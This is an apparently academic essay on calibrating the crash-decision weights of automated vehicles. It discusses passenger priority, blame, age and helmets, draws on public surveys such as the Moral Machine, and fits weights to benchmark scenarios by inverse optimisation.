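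Giving priority to passengers can leave everyone worse off if every vehicle does it. Suppose a manoeuvre lowers the passengers' expected harm by 3 and raises somebody else's by 4. A vehicle will make it if it weights harm to its passengers more than 4/3 times as heavily as harm to others. If all vehicles use that weight, and people are put at risk by such manoeuvres as often as they benefit from them as passengers, their expected harm rises overall. Manufacturers still have a commercial reason to favour passengers. Poszler and colleagues describe a 2014 Google patent for positioning a car to minimise its passengers' exposure to risk, without considering people outside. Later Google patents did consider pedestrians.

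Being a passenger is a role, so a ban on weighting by personal characteristics doesn't cover it. The European rules, as Poszler and colleagues report them, would rule out a passenger weight above 1. Both of Evans and colleagues' moral profiles would then be hard to reconcile with the rules, because threshold egoism explicitly favours passengers and even risk-averse altruism puts them first when they are in severe danger.

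Some people also object to a weight below 1. The Ethics Commission held that nobody may oblige a car's user to die for others, and that protecting oneself doesn't automatically come second. The same objection applies even to a weight of 1, because with equal weights the passengers hit the wall in the street case. The commission didn't resolve this tension. It added only that people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved, so a car may not save its passengers by mounting an occupied pavement.

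### Responsibility for the danger

Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, describe a child who steps out from behind parked cars, too close for the vehicle to stop. The vehicle could swerve onto the pavement, but an adult is walking there. They note that one might think the adult is entitled to more protection than somebody who carelessly steps into the road. In a starker example from *According to Whose Morals?*, a motorcyclist runs a red light into the path of an automated vehicle, which could spare the motorcyclist and its own passenger by hitting an innocent cyclist. It seems wrong to make the cyclist suffer for the motorcyclist's decision. Hölzer thinks that most real dilemmas would start with somebody breaking the law, so the question of fault would come up often.

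The software can account for this in two ways, which behave differently. It can reduce the weight of whoever caused the danger, or it can prohibit the vehicle from steering into anyone uninvolved, as in the last part of rule 9. Suppose the expected harm, leaving the passenger aside, is 8 if the vehicle hits the motorcyclist and 6 if it hits the cyclist. With equal weights, it hits the cyclist. Reducing the motorcyclist's weight to 0.7 lowers the first total to 5.6, so the vehicle hits the motorcyclist. The prohibition gives the same result without changing the weights.

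If a wall replaces the cyclist as the alternative, with an expected harm of 7 to the passenger, a vehicle under the prohibition still compares 8 with 7 and hits the wall. With the reduced weight, it compares 5.6 with 7 and hits the motorcyclist. The reduced weight was meant to protect bystanders, but it also lowers the motorcyclist's protection when there are none. The prohibition has a drawback too, because it applies however many lives are at stake. Participants in Bergmann and colleagues' driving simulation were willing to swerve onto a pavement if this saved more people.

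The prohibition requires a definition of "uninvolved", but the commission doesn't give one. An adult on the pavement surely qualifies. People in the oncoming car are obeying the law, but they are taking part in traffic and so helping to create its risks.

Reducing someone's weight for stepping into the road raises further problems. A person can cause a danger without being to blame for it, as when a four-year-old runs after a ball, and the same is often true of a confused adult. The reduction would therefore fall heavily on children and people with dementia, indirectly making weights depend on age and mental constitution. It would also be disproportionate, since the usual penalty for careless crossing is at most a small fine.

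Weighting road users by blame also raises the question of who assigns it. The Ethics Commission observed that courts judge emergencies afterwards, in the light of special circumstances, and that nobody can readily program such judgments in advance. Software would have to assign blame within milliseconds, and *According to Whose Morals?* denies that a vehicle can establish responsibility in that time. It might detect that a light was red but could hardly find out that the motorcyclist's brakes had failed. The manufacturer would also be writing the rules for assigning blame in crashes for which it might be liable.

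The principle can also count against passengers. Poszler and colleagues cite the view that drivers bear moral responsibility for collisions, however careful they are, because they choose an activity that threatens others. If the same is true of people who choose to ride in automated vehicles, the discount applies to them in every crash. These objections are stronger against a general discount than against the prohibition, which only requires the vehicle to recognise a few clear cases, such as a person standing on the pavement.

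### Age as a preference and age as frailty

Age can enter the calculation twice. The weight can reflect a social preference for sparing the young (or, in some cultures, the old), and the harm scale can reflect older people's frailty. These two effects can favor different people. Suppose a vehicle must hit one of two pedestrians, aged 40 and 70, at a speed that gives the younger a 10% risk of serious injury. If the older person's odds are 2.4 times as high, as in Monfort and Mueller's figures, their risk is about 21%. Suppose also that the society prefers to spare the younger person and gives the younger person a weight of 2.5.

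| What the software includes | Weighted harm, aged 40 | Weighted harm, aged 70 | Who is hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | Tie |
| Frailty only | 0.10 | 0.21 | The 40-year-old |
| Social preference only | 0.25 | 0.10 | The 70-year-old |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.21 | The 70-year-old |

The usual argument for favouring the young is that they have more life to lose. Hölzer discusses a 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who find that utilitarians would favour the young for this reason, Kantians would forbid any such distinction, and public opinion is divided. Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights as a tie-breaker, and since most jurisdictions ban age discrimination, they conclude that vehicles should ignore age. Hölzer doubts that this adds an independent argument, since the ban may just restate the moral view that people of all ages count equally. The ban does add legal force,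 though, and German law already excludes the 2.5.

Frailty is more difficult. A defender can say that 0.21 is a prediction, not a judgment of what old people are worth. The software gives a unit of harm the same value whoever suffers it, and would underestimate the older person's injuries if it ignored age. An opponent can reply that the vehicle still hits one person and not the other because of their ages. The German government's notes, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, give physical constitution as an example of a forbidden ground, and frailty is part of physical constitution. The frailty prediction is more likely to be allowed under the law, which forbids "weighting", than under rule 9, which forbids "any distinction".

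A ban on age weights would also be easy to evade if it didn't cover the harm scale. A developer forbidden to use an age weight of 2.5 could multiply the harm estimate by 2.5 instead, and the vehicle would behave the same way. If regulators allow age in the harm scale, they should at least require the age term to match injury records.

Hölzer reports that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people involved. Poszler and colleagues cite work that suggests sensors could estimate some of these features. A clear camera image often shows whether someone is a child, but it is difficult to detect this reliably at night, in rain and in a fraction of a second. Sensors may well improve, so their current limits are a poor basis for a permanent rule. Someone who opposes age weights only because sensors are unreliable would have to accept them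 once the sensors were good enough.

### Occupation and other social traits

The best argument for counting occupation is that some people's survival helps others. A surgeon may go on to save lives, and emergency planners have sometimes prioritized people for similar reasons. Evans and colleagues mention profession and socio-economic level among the features a valence could cover, but endorse neither.

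The case against is much stronger. A person's usefulness to others doesn't make an injury hurt any less, and a vehicle that protected high earners would add to advantages they already have. Public support for favouring people of high status also largely disappears when a survey offers equal treatment as an answer. The Moral Machine, a very large online survey of crash dilemmas, included social status. According to Hölzer, the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, who helped run the survey, has explained that the researchers did this to show the limits of using such surveys for policy. The commission's list of personal features doesn't include occupation, but it is hard to see how a ban on any distinction based on personal features could allow distinctions based on occupation.

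A camera cannot tell that a cyclist is a surgeon. Evans and colleagues point out that vehicles might also receive information from people's devices, so a phone could in principle broadcast its owner's job, age or health. People would then have to give up their privacy to get full protection, and anyone without a phone would not get it.

### The helmet case and incentives

Evans and colleagues use a case devised by the transport researcher Noah Goodall to show how a weight can affect behaviour before any crash. An automated vehicle must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Suppose the expected harm is 4 to the rider with the helmet and 6 to the rider without. A vehicle that minimises harm hits the helmeted rider, who is worse off for having been careful. If riders learn of this, they have a reason not to wear helmets, and traffic as a whole becomes more dangerous.

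The developers could reverse the choice by giving the helmeted rider a weight above 1.5. The vehicle would then hit the person it is likely to injure more, and where helmets are compulsory it would appear to punish riders for breaking the law. Evans and colleagues call this an uncomfortable form of technological paternalism. The developers could also ignore helmets. If the software scored both riders at 5 and broke the tie at random, it would target neither, but the average harm would be 5 when it could have been 4.

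Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because the harm scale alone creates the incentive here. Evans and colleagues suggest that it might be wise to ignore helmets despite their clear effect on injury, or else to let public opinion settle the matter through the valence.

The incentive to ride without a helmet is probably weak in practice. In an ordinary crash, a helmet reduces a rider's harm from 6 to 4. When a vehicle has to choose between two riders, wearing one raises the harm from 0 to 4, assuming the worst case for helmets, in which the other rider always makes the opposite choice. If a share $p$ of a rider's crashes involve such a choice by the vehicle, the expected harm is 4 with a helmet and $6(1-p)$ without, so the helmet is worth wearing unless $p$ is more than one-third. The real share must be far smaller. But riders may not do this calculation, and a headline about cars that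 aim at helmets could do more harm than the cars by discouraging riders from wearing them. Hitting the careful rider is also still unfair, however rare the case is.

The same thing can happen with any feature that people can change and vehicles can detect. A vehicle that minimises harm will tend to steer towards the sturdier of two cars, so people who paid for a safer car become more likely to be hit. If phones broadcast personal details, some people would claim to be children. Developers could avoid these effects by using only features that people cannot change, but those include age and sex, which rule 9 prohibits using.

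Some incentives are useful. A modest extra weight for pedestrians gives people a small reason to walk, and walkers endanger others less than drivers do. Giving red-light runners less protection would discourage running red lights, though it is unlikely to deter anyone who isn't already deterred by the risk of a crash.

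## Choosing the benchmark scenarios and the desired outcomes

Once the developers decide which differences between road users may carry a weight, they need benchmark scenarios to fit the weights to. Engineers can describe the traffic situations, but the desired outcomes are moral judgments, so the developers must choose whose judgments to use.

### What a scenario has to specify

The weighted sum needs only the expected harm to each person under each action. To work that out, engineers need to know:

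- the road layout, and the position, speed, direction and mass of every vehicle
- where people on foot or on bicycles are and how they are moving
- who is in each vehicle
- every action open to the automated vehicle, including braking hard in its own lane
- the possible results of each action and their probabilities
- the harm to each person in each result

If the decision rule includes prohibitions, such as one on steering into uninvolved people, the description must also specify who is uninvolved and who is obeying the traffic rules.

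Recording each scenario's speeds and masses takes longer than recording only the harms, but it lets engineers recalculate the harms if they later correct the harm scale. The judgment about what the vehicle should do still stands.

A desired outcome can forbid an action instead of choosing one. Evans and colleagues suggest starting from standards that specify which types of collision the vehicle may consider in which road environments, and which it may not. Forbidding an action constrains the weights less than choosing one. If the people responsible decide that the car in the street case should hit the wall, hitting the wall must have a lower total than both alternatives. If they decide only that it must not hit the oncoming car, at least one of the other two actions must have a lower total than hitting that car, and many more sets of weights meet this condition.

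### Cases close to the tipping point

In the earlier example of the passenger and the cyclist, action A gives each of them a harm of 4, while action B gives the passenger 1 and the cyclist 6. With the passenger's weight at 1, the vehicle picks A if the cyclist's weight is above 1.5. Changing the cyclist's harm under B moves this tipping point. Suppose the people responsible judge four versions of the case:

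| Cyclist's harm under B | The vehicle picks A if the cyclist's weight is above | Desired outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | B |
| 6 | 1.5 | A |
| 8 | 0.75 | A |
| 16 | 0.25 | A |

The first two rows limit the weight to between 1.5 and 3. The other two don't narrow this range, because any weight above 1.5 satisfies them. In a fifth version with a harm of 5.5, the vehicle's choice would change at a weight of 2, so either desired outcome would narrow the range further. A case is informative if the weight at which the choice changes is among those still possible.

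Such cases are also the hardest to judge and the most sensitive to errors in the harms. If the cyclist's harm in the second row is really 6.6, only 10% higher, the tipping point falls from 1.5 to 1.15. A sensible set therefore also includes some easy cases, like the fourth row, to catch large mistakes.

Another approach is to ask people directly for the tipping point. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with 111 Americans recruited online. Each participant programmed their own car for a situation where it would hit either a wall, endangering the participant, or five pedestrians. For each of five levels of risk to the driver, from a 10% to a 90% chance of serious injury, participants could set the risk to the pedestrians above which the car should hit the wall. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but always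 stayed below it.

If each of the five pedestrians faces the stated risk, equal weights would put the threshold at a fifth of the driver's, or 10% when the driver faces 50%. Somebody who sets it at 30% is weighting harm to the driver three times as heavily as harm to a pedestrian. A single answer of this kind gives a weight, whereas a choice between two actions gives only an upper or lower limit. (The published averages are harder to interpret, because they count people who always chose the wall as 0 and people who always chose the pedestrians as 100.)

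### Harms that always change together

A person's weight has no effect on the choice between two actions if their expected harm is the same under both. In the street case, the pedestrian's expected harm is 1.57 whether the car hits the wall or the oncoming car, so a judgment about which of those two actions is better does not constrain the pedestrian's weight.

Benchmark scenarios also can't determine two people's weights separately if their harms always change in the same proportion. Suppose a pedestrian stands next to the cyclist in every scenario and suffers the same harm. Action A then totals $4 + 4(w_c + w_p)$ and action B totals $1 + 6(w_c + w_p)$, where $w_c$ and $w_p$ are the weights of the cyclist and the pedestrian. The vehicle picks A if the two weights add up to more than 1.5. Weights of 0.8 and 0.8 meet this condition, and so do 1.5 and 0.1. Adding hundreds of scenarios with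 the same pairing would narrow the range for the sum but would not determine the individual weights. The developers need at least one scenario that changes the cyclist's harm without changing the pedestrian's, or changes the two in different proportions.

One limitation of De Melo and colleagues' first experiment, with 94 participants, is that the driver and the pedestrians always faced the same risk, $r$, which ranged from 10% to 90%. A weighted sum compares $w_d r$ with $5 w_p r$, where $w_d$ and $w_p$ are the weights for the driver and each pedestrian. Since $r$ cancels out, anyone who followed this rule would give the same answer at all five risk levels. But participants chose the wall less often as the risk rose, so at least some of them weren't applying fixed weights to probabilities of injury. A second experiment, with 276 new participants, varied the two risks separately and found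 that both affected the choice.

### Sources of desired outcomes

The law has the best claim to authority, because it already binds everyone on the road and an elected parliament can change it. Its main weakness is that it rarely specifies which of two crashes is better. Traffic rules also assume a human driver. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, use the examples of speeding and mounting the pavement to argue that neither current rules nor new rules written specially for automated vehicles are appropriate. They propose mathematical goal functions instead, but someone would still have to set any weights those functions contain.

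Technical standards can be more specific than statutes, and experts can revise them more quickly. The International Organization for Standardization's draft *Road Traffic Safety (RTS)* (2022) covers the ethics of autonomous vehicle safety. However, the committees that write standards are unelected, which is a problem if a standard determines whom a car hits.

Expert panels can properly understand a scenario, including its probabilities, and must give reasons for their judgments. Evans and colleagues want experts to identify the morally relevant facts and devise the decision rules, guided by studies of what the public accepts. But experts also disagree, and the German Ethics Commission could not settle what a vehicle should do when several people are already in imminent danger, which is the kind of case needed to calibrate the weights.

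Public surveys get their authority from the people who will bear the risk. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that judgments made in advance deserve particular respect, because drivers in a real emergency favour themselves. They suggest that software trained on a representative sample's judgments could count as an aggregate consensus, and mention a popular vote. But the public may be wrong, and Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, points out that there is a moral reason to reject a collective judgment that favours immoral principles. Respondents may also give quick answers to questions they have never thought about.

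In citizen deliberation, a group hears evidence and discusses the cases before answering. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* takes its name from reflective equilibrium, in which philosophers adjust principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Deliberation gives people a chance to notice that two of their answers conflict, which a survey seldom does. But the groups are small, so much depends on who takes part, and members may follow one another. In a fourth experiment, with 200 participants, De Melo and colleagues told some that most people in past studies had chosen the wall (just over half at the lowest risk) and told others that only a minority had. Participants who were told that most people had chosen the wall chose it more often themselves.

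These sources can serve different purposes. The law can rule out some outcomes before anyone is asked to judge them, as the German ban on weighting personal characteristics does. Experts can write the scenarios and check the harms. The public can then judge the cases. Deliberation is too slow for hundreds of cases, so it can be reserved for the few that divide people most.

### The Moral Machine

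Researchers have mostly chosen the desired outcomes by asking the public. The largest survey was the Moral Machine, a website that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Visitors saw pictures of a driverless car that would kill one of two groups and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness, social status and species, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports on 40 million decisions, made in ten languages by people in 233 countries and territories.

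The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, list the weaker preferences, which were for sparing people who obeyed the law, people of high status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers. There was also a small preference for staying on course.

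According to MIT News, answers from the 491,921 respondents who gave personal details did not differ markedly by age, education, income, politics and so on, but answers differed more between countries. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into western, eastern and southern clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in the eastern cluster, which includes many East Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in the southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America.

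Developers then have to decide whether a car should behave differently in different countries. *The Relativistic Car* explains how the answer can depend on one's view of morality. A relativist can hold that the same action is right in one society and wrong in another if the societies' dominant beliefs differ. A universalist has to say that one of the societies is mistaken, and a survey of either can't settle which.

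The Moral Machine's pictures make poor benchmark scenarios because they lack speeds, probabilities and nonfatal injuries. Harm is all or nothing, so researchers can find a tipping point only by varying the number of victims. If respondents spare one child over one adult, the child's weight must be higher, but it could be 1.1 or 10 times the adult's. Respondents were also self-selected, and many did not finish. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* began with data from 1.3 million people and kept 51,122 after dropping incomplete sessions and repeat visitors.

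Respondents' reasons for their answers are also unclear. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) ask whether respondents spared children because children are more vulnerable or because they have lived less of their lives. The difference matters a great deal for calibration, because vulnerability belongs in the harm scale, while a preference for saving people with more years left to live would belong in the weight.

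Later surveys support the general pattern but not any particular numbers. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The qualitative pattern was the same in every country, but its strength varied substantially. A 2022 survey, *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, found a much stronger preference for protecting pedestrians in Japan than in the UK. It suggests several possible explanations, including a sense of social responsibility, low car ownership and recent news about accidents involving elderly drivers. If the news coverage caused the difference, a weight fitted to those answers could soon be out of date.

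### Approving of a car but not wanting to ride in it

Another problem with public opinion is that people may approve of cars they are reluctant to buy. In an earlier study, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) put a series of dilemmas to nearly 2,000 Americans in six online surveys. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the third, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. Participants also opposed a legal requirement for cars to sacrifice their passengers, and their median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it.

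Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else to have the self-sacrificing car. They warn that requiring such cars could cause more deaths than it prevented if it discouraged people from adopting automated vehicles.

Developers would therefore get very different passenger weights depending on whether they asked people what is moral or what they would buy. The moral question seems the right one for choosing desired outcomes, because those outcomes set a rule for everybody, while answers about buying mainly predict demand. Demand still matters, but a manufacturer or regulator can account for it openly instead of hiding it in the weights.

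These surveys also show how hard it is to isolate a weight. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. Participants may have given the passenger a higher weight, or they may have disliked swerving, since the passenger died only if the car swerved. Varying the number of pedestrians can't separate these explanations. In the fourth survey, participants also gave low marks to a car that swerved into one pedestrian to save another, with no passenger at risk, so part of the reluctance seems to be about swerving when it doesn't reduce the number of deaths.

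More recent experiments in virtual reality, in which participants wear a headset and see the road as a driver would, have often found people willing to sacrifice themselves. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers on the method. In Bergmann and colleagues' driving simulation, about 70% of participants accepted their own death to save five to seven pedestrians. In a much smaller study, none of the 15 participants sacrificed themselves. Participants face no real danger in a simulation, so the higher figures may reflect people's ideals more than what they would do.

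### Sharing out everyday risk

Krügel and Uhl's survey asked about the small risks of ordinary traffic rather than certain death. In December 2021 they showed 1,807 people, representative of Germany by age, sex and federal state, a picture of a yellow automated car driving between two other road users. Each participant saw one of 29 situations and moved the yellow car left or right in 99 small steps to where they thought it should drive. They knew that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that the risk of hitting a vehicle grew as the yellow car got closer to it. The middle position had the lowest total risk of a collision.

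With one person in each of the other cars, participants put the yellow car almost exactly in the middle. When one of those cars held more people, participants moved the yellow car away from it, accepting a higher overall chance of a crash to make the worst crash less likely. Each extra person moved the average position by about 2.2 steps when the yellow car was empty and 1.6 steps when participants imagined themselves inside it, but the difference was not statistically significant. With five people in one car and one in the other, the shift is about nine steps when the yellow car is empty and six and a half when participants imagine themselves inside it.

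Leaving the middle also raises the risk to the yellow car's own passenger, so these participants accepted extra danger for the sake of strangers. Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back to check whether they had understood this. Of 108 people, 92% correctly said that the middle was safest for the yellow car.

Krügel and Uhl contrast this with the earlier American surveys and suggest that people are more altruistic about small risks than about certain death. Someone might enter a burning building, for example, if there were a fair chance of getting out. This explanation is plausible, but the studies asked different questions. The German participants said where the car should drive, which is close to saying what is moral, and the American participants were also altruistic when asked what is moral. Krügel and Uhl did not ask whether participants would buy such a car.

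When the neighbour on the right was a cyclist instead of a car with one person in it, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.088). Every collision was fatal for everyone, so fragility couldn't explain any extra room, and any preference for the cyclist would belong in the weight. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists might deserve a bonus because they impose less risk on others.

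Converting the positions into weights requires one more piece of information. Suppose the chance of hitting a car falls by a fixed proportion with each step away from it, so that it is proportional to $e^{-\alpha x}$ at a distance of $x$ steps. If the fuller car holds $n$ people with a weight of $w$ each, the other holds one person with a weight of 1, and $L$ is the total distance between them, an empty yellow car minimises weighted expected deaths at

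$$x = \frac{L}{2} + \frac{\ln(nw)}{2\alpha}$$

steps from the fuller car. If each step cuts the chance of a collision by 9%, equal weights produce a shift of about nine steps for five people against one, which is what participants chose. If each step cuts it by 20%, the same nine steps imply that each person in the fuller car has a weight of about 10. Participants saw the risk as red bars and not as figures, so their answers can't tell us which of these they had in mind. A version of the survey that stated the probabilities would be much more useful for calibration.

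### What trolley cases leave out

Krügel and Uhl designed their study partly in response to a long-running complaint about trolley cases. These cases are named after a thought experiment by the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five people but will then kill one. In the automated version, the car has two options, each with a certain outcome, and both harm somebody.

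Critics say that real crashes differ from trolley cases. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue that reasoning about risk differs in kind from reasoning about certain outcomes. Trolley cases also usually leave out who caused the danger and what the manufacturer owes its passengers. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that such cases will arise at all. A car going slowly enough to make a choice can usually avoid the crash, and one going too fast to avoid it probably can't control whom it hits.

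Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, goes further and argues that braking in a straight line is always the least risky option, given how tyres grip and how little the car can know. If that is right, the car should brake this way in every emergency involving a single automated car, and there is nothing to calibrate. "Always" seems too strong when the car has a clear view of a safer place to crash, but the argument is a good reason to include braking in lane among the available actions. The public may also favour this option. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this gave the best result. Respondents can't express that preference in a survey that only lets them choose between two victims.

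Keeling defends trolley cases by separating the question of what matters morally from the question of how to act when the outcome is uncertain. In standard decision theory, an agent gives each outcome a value and averages the values, weighted by probability. Trolley cases are only about the values. They are simplifications like the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that doesn't exist but still helps to predict how real gases behave. Keeling agrees that trolley cases can't supply the whole answer. But if a case shows that one factor matters, the existence of other factors doesn't change that.

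The defence works better for choosing which factors to weigh than for setting their weights. The weighted sum separates value from probability in the way Keeling describes, so a weight fitted to scenarios where death is certain should carry over to a 10% risk of injury. But de Melo and colleagues' first experiment suggests that people's judgments don't carry over as well, since participants' choices changed with the level of risk even though everyone in a given scenario faced the same risk. Developers who want the car to follow people's preferences at low risk should ask them about low-risk scenarios.

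Keeling also accepts a decisive objection to software that uses trolley cases as instructions for crashes. Such software assumes that the number of people involved and each person's chance of survival are known. Calibration largely avoids this problem because it uses the cases to set weights beforehand, and the car then applies those weights to its own uncertain estimates.

One of Keeling's examples is a problem for weights. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist hits and kills the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, because killing someone is different from letting people die. If there are ten pedestrians and the desired outcome is to brake, a weighted sum produces that outcome only if the motorcyclist's weight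 is more than ten times a pedestrian's, which would be absurd in other crashes. The sensible response is to keep the weights unchanged and add a rule against driving into people to save others.

### Text, screens and headsets

If people's answers depended on how researchers presented the cases, developers would have to decide which presentation to trust. Sütfeld and colleagues tested for this in two experiments, with 85 and 93 participants. Participants chose which of two obstacles to spare, shown either as words on a plain background or as figures on a realistic road. In the first experiment, some participants used a headset and had about four seconds to answer, while others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. In the second, everyone used a headset and had either about four seconds or less than two.

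The answers hardly changed. In all conditions, participants spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%. Realism had its clearest effect in the second experiment, where participants valued elderly people more when they saw a figure instead of the word. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the word made age stand out, or that participants mistook some elderly figures for younger adults. Having less than two seconds to answer weakened the preference for the young, possibly because participants made more mistakes or had no time to think. Most participants were students, so the experiments are better evidence about the method than about public opinion.

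Responses to other dilemmas depend more on how they are presented. In the footbridge case, the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which 70% pushed him in virtual reality, while 20% of those who read the case approved. A repeat with more people found 63% and 10%. Choosing between two obstacles on a road doesn't involve pushing anyone, which may be why responses to traffic dilemmas are more stable. But developers should be careful with scenarios in which the car uses one person to save others, as in Keeling's motorcycle case.

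For most benchmark scenarios, then, text or simple pictures should be good enough, and they are far cheaper than headsets. They also give people time to think. In another study that Pucci and Gagliardi review, drivers in a simulator had two seconds and poor visibility, and more than a third failed to save five pedestrians even when there was nobody on the other side. Developers want to know what people think the car should do, so they can't use these failed reactions as desired outcomes.

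### Emergencies and ordinary driving

Evans and colleagues' separate proposal, to use dilemmas to fit the weights that steer the car in normal driving, assumes that the same priorities apply in both. Gros and colleagues tested something close to this with 100 people on a university campus, all aged 18 to 34. Participants read pairs of scenarios, one critical, meaning that somebody might die, and one non-critical. In one critical scenario, an empty car with failed brakes approaches two pedestrians, a lawyer and a supermarket cashier. For each scenario, participants rated how relevant ten attributes were to the car's decision, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), and explained their answers. Gros and colleagues treated four of the differences as significant:

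| Attribute | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Avoiding damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |

Social status came last in both kinds of scenario. Participants could also propose their own attributes, which led Gros and colleagues to add environmental harm and energy efficiency. They conclude that the weights may need to change with how critical the situation is.

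The ratings measure relevance rather than weight, so they don't establish that people's weights shift. In ordinary driving the chance of injury is small, so expected harm is small too. A participant could reasonably rate physical harm as less relevant there while giving each unit of it the same weight as in an emergency. The four shifts also concern the balance between injuries, the law and repair bills, or between kinds of injury, rather than between one person's claim and another's. The ratings closest to that comparison, for a person's vulnerability and for their responsibility for the danger, did not change significantly. To find out whether people's weights shift, researchers would have to ask the same participants to trade a pedestrian's risk against a passenger's, with stated probabilities, in both an emergency and an ordinary drive.

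## Finding the weights that reproduce the desired outcomes

Once the people responsible have said what the vehicle should do in each benchmark scenario, finding the weights is mostly arithmetic. Each desired outcome rules out some weights, and those that remain form the acceptable range.

### One inequality for each rejected action

Under the weighted sum, the vehicle takes the action with the smallest total. For it to take the desired action $a^*$, that action's total must be no larger than the total for any rejected action $b$:

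$$\sum_i w_i\, h_i(a^*) \le \sum_i w_i\, h_i(b)$$

Engineers have already worked out the expected harms, so only the weights are unknown. Each comparison is therefore a linear inequality, in which every weight is multiplied by a fixed number and the results are added. A scenario with three possible actions gives two inequalities, so twenty such scenarios give forty.

Setting every weight to zero would satisfy all the conditions, because every total would be zero. To prevent this, the developers fix one weight at 1 and measure the others against it. This doesn't affect the vehicle's choices, which depend only on the ratios between weights. The developers should also rule out negative weights, which would make the vehicle count harm to somebody as a benefit.

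The street case is a convenient test, because Evans and colleagues published its expected harms at two speeds:

| Speed | Action | Harm to own passengers | Harm to oncoming car | Harm to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Hit the oncoming car | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| 15 m/s | Hit the pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| 15 m/s | Hit the wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 7.5 m/s | Hit the oncoming car | 4.08 | 9.76 | 0.56 |
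| 7.5 m/s | Hit the pedestrian | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.51 |
| 7.5 m/s | Hit the wall | 4.86 | 0 | 0.56 |

Fix the passengers' weight at 1, and write $c$ for the oncoming car's weight and $p$ for the pedestrian's. Suppose the vehicle should hit the wall rather than the oncoming car at 15 m/s. Then

$$12.64 + 1.57p \le 7.02 + 15.12c + 1.57p$$

The pedestrian's terms cancel, leaving $5.62 \le 15.12c$, so the oncoming car's weight must be at least 0.37.

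An outcome that only forbids an action is harder to handle. It requires at least one of the other actions to have a lower total, and a list of inequalities that must all hold can't express that condition. The developers can solve the problem once for each alternative action and combine the resulting ranges of weights. The contractarian rule needs similar treatment because it compares the largest weighted harms instead of the sums.

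### Preference disaggregation and inverse optimisation

Preference disaggregation, a branch of decision analysis, addresses this kind of problem. People judge whole options, and an analyst works backwards to a scoring formula that agrees with their judgments. *Estimating the Weights for Multiple Attributes in a Composite Criterion* (Srinivasan and Shocker, 1973) estimates the weight of each attribute from an expert's judgments about which of two options is better. One application was a measure of managerial success. *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making* (Jacquet-Lagreze and Siskos, 1982) starts from a ranking of several options and fits a curve for each criterion instead of a single weight. The method is called UTA, from the French for "additive utilities".

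Greco, Mousseau and Slowinski (2005), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, give the same reason for working backwards as applies to vehicles, which is that judging examples takes people less mental effort than stating weights directly. Teaching slides from the MCDA Summer School (2018), a course on decisions with several criteria, allow the examples to be past decisions as well as fictitious ones. Developers could therefore include real crashes among their benchmark scenarios.

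Inverse optimisation, a method from operations research, starts with a decision and finds an objective that makes it the best, the reverse of ordinary optimisation. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, trace their field's interest in it to work on earthquakes in the early 1990s. Seismologists knew when shock waves arrived at their stations but not how fast the waves crossed each patch of ground. By assuming that the waves took the quickest route, they could work out crossing times that made the observed routes the quickest.

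In their review *Inverse Optimization*, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) define a decision's inverse-feasible set as the set of all parameters that make the decision optimal. Each benchmark scenario has such a set, and the acceptable range of weights is where these sets overlap. They warn that comparing the desired decision with every alternative is impractical in general, because there may be far too many. A vehicle with three possible crashes has only two alternatives to check, so this method, the simplest, works well here.

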